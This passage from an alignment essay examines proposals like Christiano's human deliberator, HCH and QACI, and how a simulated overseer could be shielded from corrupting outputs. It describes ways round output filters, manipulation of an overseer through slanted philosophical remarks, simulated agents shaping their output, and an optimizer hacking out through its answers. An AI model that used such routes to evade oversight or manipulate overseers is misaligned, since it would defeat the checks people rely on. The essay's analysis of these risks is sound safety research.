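The second premise reduces to a doubt about whether one man can form the concepts at all. In the 2012 discussion, a reader who liked the proposal worried that the human must be above some threshold of intelligence, since a village fool would fail. The reader asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person is above it. An unrestricted deliberator could use the computer to make himself cleverer or to find cleverer colleagues. A filter removes much of that help, so it raises the threshold. People also developed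 their best concepts by arguing with one another, often over many generations, and nobody has tested what a single mind would do with 300 years and almost no new input.

The outer AI may also make the deliberation urgent again, because it has to act in the real world while it is still uncertain about what the deliberator will conclude. Participants in the same discussion worried that such an AI would first gather resources, before it had any moral guidance. One of them granted that in principle the AI only has to reason about the deliberation, but thought that in practice it might have to run the deliberation, and might consume the universe to do so. A longer deliberation could therefore do harm in the real world if it made the conclusion harder to guess or compute.

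The first premise also changes, because the deliberator's computer can search for proofs by plain enumeration, with no hostile AI deciding which theorems to leave unproved. But an exhaustive search is the hardest test of a proof checker, so the deliberator needs a better checker than Alice does.

The third premise holds unchanged. If a program selects which theorems he sees, he faces the same selective helper as before, and he doesn't learn what it left out just by having plenty of time.

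### Small messages for many readers

The deliberator might get more thinking done by dividing the work among many copies of itself, each reading too little to be in danger. This idea comes from *iterated distillation and amplification*, Christiano's later plan for training AI, in which a human overseer answers a question with the help of assistants. A model learns to imitate the group, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round.

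Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes an idealized version in which each human may pass subquestions to copies of himself, who may do the same, up to a total of *n* calls. Its example question is "What is 351 · 5019?" One copy could ask a second for 351 · 5000 and a third for 351 · 19, then add their answers, 1,755,000 and 6,669, to get 1,761,669. Without a limit on *n*, the arrangement is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". AI developers could only approximate it, but the deliberator has H as a program and could run very large versions exactly.

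Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who reads ordinary language for 15 minutes to a day. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may read only messages from a fixed finite set, including the replies to his own subquestions. He can pass longer material to other copies of himself without looking at it.

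For example, a copy might receive the question "Is argument [1] sound?", where [1] stands for a 6,000-character text that he doesn't see. He asks a program to split the text into sentences and sends another copy the question "Does [2] follow from [3]?" That copy asks what kind of claim [2] makes, and so on, until a copy reads a phrase such as "pain is bad" and gives an opinion on it.

*Universality and Security Amplification*, the essay in which Christiano set out this idea, suggests how large the set of messages could be. He would feel pretty safe if it had 10^8 messages, pretty unsafe if it had 10^30, and unsure in between. These sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. Saunders translates them into 5 to 20 lowercase letters, or 2 to 7 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. (He also gives 10 to 38 words of typical English, which looks generous, since it allows fewer than three bits a word.)

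Christiano bases his confidence in the lower figure on an imagined search for attacks. A person who wrote one random question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He expects that if they looked for dangerous questions on purpose, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so a test of 100 million random questions looks practical. He would be surprised if the test found an attack on a careful overseer, but nobody has run it, and his figures are guesses.

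The scheme's advantage over a single reader is that every copy starts fresh. The number of possible transcripts would multiply daily if one man read 27 bits a day, but each copy stops after its 27 bits, so the same 10^8 possible messages cover every copy, however many there are. The whole 6,000-character argument would fit in about 1,800 such messages, though no single copy would read all of it.

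Inspectors could also check the set completely. Saunders notes that one could record the human's response to every message and replace him with the resulting lookup table. At 30 seconds an entry, about 400 people could read a table of 10^8 entries in a working year, but a table of 10^30 entries would take them 10^22 times as long.

All this requires that large questions really do break into small ones. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

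k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person asked for a random question would produce Q. He supposes that half the time this person thinks of some other question and then picks one of the *N* subquestions it leads to. "When did the war begin?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it collects probability from both. A subquestion is simpler than the original if the original accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. With *N* = 16 the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must discard about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition, but it shows what a proof would need: every question above some small size must lead to simpler ones, and every question below that size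 must be harmless.

### Whether the pieces can do the work

Some abilities can't be divided into smaller tasks. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the plan, gave the example of translation. A good translator uses knowledge that he can't state and can apply only to a whole sentence, so the translation gets worse if nobody may read the whole sentence. Christiano accepts this, and expects that after enough rounds the group may not know French at all and can only recommend a dictionary. He hopes that such a limited overseer is still *universal*, meaning that enough copies together could become as clever as one likes.

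Christiano has some informal evidence from a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and a judge who can't see the picture hears their reasons. One debater says it is a cat because it has pointed ears and, when pressed, says that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. Eventually the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily, so a group of people who each see one pixel could perhaps recognise a cat. But three rounds are very few, and the honest debater had seen the whole picture, which nobody in such a group would have.

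The loss could be more serious in ethics. Much of what a person knows about cruelty or kindness may be like the translator's French, in that he can apply it to a whole situation but can't write it down. Errors would also be harder to notice. Dai asked how a group that translates by explicit rules would recover if its theory of language were wrong. A translator working alone can hear that a finished sentence sounds odd, but nobody in the group reads the whole sentence. Similarly, a person who sees that his principles recommend something monstrous can recoil and look for the mistake. Nobody could do this in a group whose members each see only a few words.

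Dai also doubts that such a group could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs. Millions of people passing small messages can imitate any computer if each follows a simple rule, but then each person acts as a transistor and doesn't use their own judgment about the task. For expert translation, he knew of no better method than having people imitate a neural network this way. Christiano suggested working out the sentence's meaning and then expressing it in the other language, with separate questions about idioms, grammar and plausibility at every step. This keeps human judgment in the process, but it depends on an explicit theory of language that nobody has finished.

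Saunders concludes that, in general, the group's skill can't come from its members' common sense. Its designers must work out explicitly how to reason and build this into the small steps. For a philosophical question, they would need to understand how to investigate it well enough to write rules for people who never see the question. This removes much of the reason for using a human deliberator, since Christiano wanted one because nobody could write down such rules. The deliberator could spend a few centuries trying to write them himself, and the copies could then apply them to problems too large for him, but he would still have to do the original thinking.

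Even harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky compares the hope that good parts make a good whole to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules that produce Chinese replies, and concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese because no part of it does. Yudkowsky thinks one can't infer a system's ignorance of Chinese or its good intentions from its parts in this way.

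In an example from Christiano, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks what action is best according to that description. Together, the two questions amount to a search for the action that scores highest on an approximate description, and that action may be terrible even though each question sounds innocent. A deliberator who asked his copies what he values and which future best fits those values would make the same mistake, and the inspectors could read every entry in the lookup table without finding anything wrong.

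Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, thinks the scheme needs high-bandwidth overseers and doubts that low-bandwidth ones can do much. His main worry about HCH is that careful instructions would make it less capable than rival AI systems. This matters to companies in a race, but not to the deliberator, who can use a group of any size. Dai replied that safety means little unless one also says how much the group can do, because anyone can make a group safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic. His point applies to every filter in the table.

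High-bandwidth copies would keep their common sense, but they could also corrupt one another. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile, at least one will probably do so, but the others can outvote it. Voting doesn't help among copies that have all read a corrupting argument, because the argument works on every one of them, and any of them can pass it on. Saunders takes Christiano's preference for small messages to mean that Christiano expects such an argument to turn up eventually in a large enough group of ordinary readers.

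### An attack that looks like philosophy

High-bandwidth copies would need to recognise a corrupting message before reading it. Christiano thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. In his argument, an AI assistant tries to estimate *X*, the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection. The assistant sees only *X′*, the judgment the person reaches after real conversations, and its best guess of *X* is *X″*. If the assistant knows everything an attacker knows, including that the attacker sent a message, the attacker can't expect to move *X″* in any particular direction. For example, if *X′* is a score out of 100 and the message always raises it by 20, the assistant subtracts 20.

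This depends on the defender being as capable as the attacker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones through several levels of overseers. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the stronger system is 400 Elo points ahead, and less often at larger gaps. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about 91%. The deliberator could try to avoid such a gap by giving his defensive programs as much computing power as any attacker has.

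Dai's hardest case, which doesn't require a gap, is an attacker who holds what looks like a normal human conversation about ethics while an AI chooses his words so that the listener gradually adopts a particular conclusion. Christiano worked through a simple version in which the attacker thinks of several things an honest person might naturally say and picks the one that most favours his conclusion. With four candidates each time, he exercises two bits of choice per remark, or 1,000 bits over 500 remarks.

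A proof checker can't screen remarks like "Doesn't that example show that fairness matters more than you thought?", because they aren't theorems. Vetting each message beforehand fails too, because a list of approved messages that excluded such remarks would also exclude philosophy. A limit on total length would stop the attack, but it would also stop an honest conversation of the same length.

A program could instead test whether the remarks keep pushing in the same direction. Christiano expects a defender to notice this after a while. But a friend who is right about fairness would do the same, and Christiano concedes that the defender may be unable to tell the friend from the attacker, because the defender never sees the candidate remarks the attacker passed over. Dai considers a filter that models how an uncorrupted person's views would develop and flags any surprising change. He objects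 that people's moral progress would then depend on what the filter expects.

To distinguish the attacker from the friend, a program would need a test for which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions about philosophical questions. Dai calls this the problem of *metaphilosophy*. Nobody has a formal solution, and finding one is part of the work Christiano wanted to leave to the deliberator.

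## Whether the specification or the deliberator should set the limits

The deliberator may need centuries to find a test for good philosophical reasoning, and until he has one, somebody has to decide what he may read. The designers could build the output filter *f* into the definition of the computer, so that every result passes through it whatever he types. Or they could leave the computer unrestricted and trust him to limit himself, for instance by wrapping each program in another that prints only a verdict. The wrapper protects him as well as a built-in filter does, as long as he keeps using it.

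### The case for a built-in filter

A deliberator whose judgment has been corrupted won't keep the limits that protected it, because he will think he has learned something. He may decide, for example, that his old rule against reading long outputs was too cautious. Temptation can also lead him to drop his limits without any argument, as with the commenter's simulated companion, which would start with an innocent wish for company.

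If the deliberator sets his own limits, even a very rare lapse becomes likely over a long deliberation, a risk that a filter in the definition does not carry. Suppose he has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping his limits on any given day. Over 10,000 years, or about 3.65 million days, the chance that he never drops them is about e^−3.65, or 2.6%.

Self-imposed limits are also weakest at the start, when the deliberator has the most powerful computer imaginable and no theory of what is safe to read. Christiano expected him to begin by making a pleasant place to live and some colleagues, which are among the longest outputs he could ask for. After 500 years he may have excellent reasons for reading some things and avoiding others, but he won't have them in the first week.

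### The case for leaving it to him

To build a good filter, the designers would need to know which outputs corrupt people, which is part of the philosophy they wanted to hand over to the deliberator. He will eventually know far more about this than they do, including facts about his own weaknesses that nobody can foresee.

A fixed definition also can't be repaired. Lean's developers quickly patched the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, but they couldn't have done so if that kernel had been part of the definition of U. A deliberator who discovered the bug would have to keep using a checker he knew to be unsound, whereas with a wrapper he could write a better one.

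Christiano wanted the human to be able to run subroutines that take arbitrarily long to run. This is weaker evidence against built-in filters than it looks, because an output filter doesn't limit running time. The reasoning does apply to a query budget, since the designers would have to choose the number of bits before anyone knew how many the work required. Christiano also wanted "some care" in the definition to keep the human from accidentally hanging the terminal, so he didn't object to every built-in safeguard.

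### How much structure the first program needs

Participants in the 2012 discussion debated this question about the starting program as a whole, not about output filters. One participant distinguished pointing the outer AI at a particular program's output from arranging that program so that its output is good. He thought the designers shouldn't overengineer a program whose role is basic research, and should concentrate on safeguards that encourage good research and keep hostile AI from arising inside it.

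Christiano agreed that people could think about the two jobs largely separately, but his own program had less structure. It could perform any computation, including a simulation of the outer AI, before outputting a number. He pointed out that the simulated people could watch the outer AI reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it. Under a yes/no filter, the deliberator could hardly do this himself, though he could write a program to do it for him.

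One rule is that the outer AI must not influence the people preparing U's definition. Another participant described this rule as a safety heuristic that those people might discard or change once they understood enough theory. This treats the most important limit in the scheme as self-imposed.

The participant who warned against overengineering said that the outer AI's starting principles should allow fundamental correction as the research proceeds, but have to be good enough at the start for the research to get going. By the same standard, a one-bit filter is a reasonable safeguard to begin with, while a filter that tries to recognise sound philosophy is overengineering.

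### What QACI leaves to its user

QACI, the design in which a person's answer can pose a new question to the same person, leaves nearly everything to its user. A critic asked why it relied on a person calling himself repeatedly instead of a worked-out amplification scheme such as HCH. Leake replied that it was unclear how to design such a scheme. The user will design any such scheme inside QACI, taking as long as he needs.

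The formal version by Leake and Persson, who worked at the research organisation Orthogonal, follows this policy. It evaluates the user's answer as a piece of mathematics, supplying details such as a hypothesis about which universe he is in and where in that universe the question file is. The result must be a function that scores the outer AI's possible actions between 0 and 1. The formulas limit the length of questions and answers, but they don't restrict what the user may compute or read. In Leake's examples a file holds a gigabyte, so the length limit doesn't protect against persuasion.

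A critic asked what would stop a large computation from turning into an optimizer that tries to hack its way out through the answers it returns. The reply was that nothing fundamental would, so the user has to be careful about what he runs. The critic objected that being able to do this is a large part of solving alignment. The suggested remedies were never to run large computations, or to wait until the researchers inside the deliberation had either proved that any such computation they ran was safe or slowly built an AI that accepts correction.

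Self-imposed limits are more reliable in QACI because each interval begins with the same person in the same state, so he starts every day uncorrupted and can adopt his limits afresh. Only the file carries over from day to day. He could resolve to read just its first 30 bits, but the chain would then progress very slowly. He would also have to keep the resolution every day, because if he goes wrong on one day, he can write a final answer that same evening.

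An advocate of the scheme suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 copies of the user and having a program discard garbled or missing answers. This would deal with accidents such as a coffee cup falling on the keyboard. He admitted that he had no solution if a strange idea spread through all the copies, but he thought this was unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

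### Ways around a built-in filter

Designers who prefer a built-in filter still have to make sure the deliberator can't get around it. For example, he might emulate a friend inside the machine and ask to talk to her after she has spent a year reading raw output, including a text that convinced her of something false. Her words are also the machine's output, so a strict yes/no filter reduces them to single bits. This stops her from simply repeating the text to him, but it also leaves him without company.

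Suppose the designers foresaw that he would be lonely and exempted conversation with friends. A friend who was convinced by an argument he may not read will sincerely pass it on, probably in a form that suits him better than the original. To close this gap, the exemption would have to exclude anyone who has read something he may not read, and anyone who has spoken freely with such a person.

A program could keep such a record for colleagues the designers supply, because it could log everything each of them sees and hears. It couldn't do so for people who arise inside arbitrary simulations, since nobody has a test for which parts of a running program are people. It is simpler to treat everything that comes out of the machine as output, and to place a few colleagues on the deliberator's side of the screen from the beginning, where they would share his budget.

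Scenery raises a similar problem. Suppose a program that depends on a simulated world decides each morning whether it rains in his garden. That gives him 365 bits a year, or nearly 110,000 over 300 years, which is more than twice the length of the 6,000-character argument. The rain could affect him even if he never decodes anything from it. If it rains mostly on days when he is working on one idea, he may come to dislike that idea.

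The designers can prevent this by fixing the weather before the deliberation starts. A garden that follows a fixed schedule can be as detailed as the designers like, because nobody chooses among versions of it. But the garden has to respond when the deliberator moves a chair, and if its physics is realistic enough, he could build a computer in the shed and read its output without any filter. Calculating with pencil and paper is less worrying, because at ten steps a minute for eight hours a day, he would do about 500 million steps in 300 years, which a laptop can do in about a second.

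In QACI, the deliberator's surroundings are an entire simulated world, including an internet and other people. A filter on the question file would not restrict any of this. One critic imagined that after many intervals, someone else there might build a hostile AI, which would realise it was in a simulation and write its own answer. Supporters rely partly on the interval being in the past, where the outer AI can't tamper with it.

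A built-in filter would therefore have to cover at least:

- everything the machine presents to his senses, including voices, scenery and the timing of replies
- everything read by anyone who can talk to him freely
- notes and files that pass from one session to the next
- any change he makes to his own brain, which can put in far more than he could read
- the final submission, and any successor it appoints

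The last item is the hardest to enforce, because the deliberator can submit a final program that gives a fresh copy of H an unfiltered computer and defines the goal as whatever the copy concludes. The outer AI then pursues a goal chosen by a deliberator with no filter, even though the original deliberator's screen was filtered throughout.

The designers can't ban programs that contain people, because the final program is supposed to model our world and grade what happens in it. They could let the deliberator choose only from a list of acceptable goals, but they are using a deliberator because they can't write that list themselves.

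The deliberator can bypass a built-in filter by appointing a successor, so the filter is less protective than its defenders would like. If it turns out to be a mistake, it is also easier to escape than its critics fear. The filter does ensure that he decides whether to bypass it before he has read anything long.

### Widening the filter in stages

If he is going to lift the limits eventually, it would be safer to do it gradually than in one leap to an unfiltered successor. The specification could start with yes/no answers and include a rule for letting more through:

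1. He thinks for some decades with a small budget of bits, asking only questions he has written himself.
2. He defines a narrow class of programs whose output he would like to read. It might contain the programs that print tables of a formula he has typed himself, using only addition, multiplication and comparison.
3. He states a theorem about the class, for instance that no program in it ever runs another program or consults a model of H. The proof checker replies with one bit.
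4. He judges that outputs with this property won't corrupt him.
5. He asks for the filter to let them through. The request takes effect after a year, unless he withdraws it.
6. He uses what he reads to define a larger class, and starts again at step 3.

A machine can check steps 3 and 5, but not step 4. The theorem rules out only the routes to corruption that the deliberator has thought of. The claim that no other routes exist is a claim about him, and he can't prove it without a formal definition of corruption, which nobody has. Either he or the designers must judge whether it is true.

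The year's delay in step 5 helps against temptation, because a deliberator who wants company now may not want it a year later. But it doesn't help if he has become convinced of something false, because he will wait the year and then read what he asked for.

The risk of a mistake at step 4 also grows with each widening. If each widening has a 2% chance of letting in something that corrupts him, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 widenings is about 33%. After the first mistake, he may already be corrupt when he makes the next judgment, so later stages can't be relied on to catch it.

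The deliberator could instead submit each request to widen the limits to a copy of himself that has never gone beyond the first stage. This copy is the least likely to be corrupt but also knows the least. If the reasons for the tenth widening depend on what the deliberator read after the ninth, the copy can't follow them without reading the same material.

Christiano later described another way to use a person's judgment at each step, for people who deliberate in the real world while an AI protects them. After each short period, such as an hour, one asks what fraction of his value the person lost by being replaced with the person he became. The AI's score is the product of the fractions that remain from each period and a final grade that the people give once they are wise enough. If the person loses 0.1% in each of 1,000 periods, about 37% remains. If tampering destroys everything he cared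 about in one hour, the whole score is zero, however well the later hours go.

This replaces one large judgment about corruption with many small ones, which are probably easier to make. But whoever judges each hour must understand everything relevant that the AI understands, which Christiano regarded as the central difficulty. The approach also seems vulnerable to a slow attack. The attacker in Dai's example, who slants each remark only slightly, might do the listener so little harm in any one hour that nobody would notice.

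### Running only programs he understands

Under a simpler rule, with no filter or stages, the deliberator would run only programs he understands. He could then read a million lines of output from a program that sorts his notes, which a yes/no filter would not allow.

But a person can understand every line of a program without understanding what happens when it runs. *Computation Hazards* gives the example of a program that tries every strategy in a game. If the rules allow a strategy to carry out any computation, as even fairly simple rules can, the program will eventually simulate every algorithm, including some that have moral status. Evolutionary programs are another example, because they don't distinguish between kinds of algorithm until they score the results. Similarly, the deliberator may write a search of only a few lines for the text that would most convince him, and still not understand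 what it does when it runs.

Some of those algorithms may also contain agents that influence what he sees. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that a simulated agent might realize that others are trying to understand its behaviour, and shape its output accordingly. Changes to the specification might solve individual problems of this kind, but none seemed to offer a ready general solution.

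So the rule has to require that the deliberator understand both the code and the computation it performs. One useful test is whether the program ever runs anything it found by searching. A search for a proof goes through an enormous number of strings, but the checker only compares their symbols, so he knows what happens to each one. A search for the best program has to run its candidates, and he knows very little about what most of them do.

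The two rules permit different things:

| Program | Yes/no filter | Only understood computations |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting his notes | He can't read the sorted notes | Allowed |
| Searching for a proof of his theorem | He reads the verdict | Allowed, if the checker only compares symbols |
| Simulating a village for a century | He reads one fact at a time | Forbidden |
| Searching for the most convincing text | He can read it bit by bit until his budget runs out | Forbidden, because it runs a simulated reader |

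The rule of understanding is better at stopping him from asking a dangerous question, while the filter limits the damage if he asks one anyway. He could combine them by reading freely from computations he understands and taking only single bits from the rest. That would also be a sensible first step in widening what he can see under the staged design.

The rule has a weakness as a self-imposed limit, because a man can feel that he understands something when he doesn't, especially after reading a persuasive text. He can partly guard against this by making predictions. Before he reads the output of a sorting program, he can write down how many lines it will have, which will come first, and that every line will come from his input. A simple program can check these predictions and show him the output only if they are all correct. If he can't think of any predictions, he doesn't understand the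 computation well enough to read its output.
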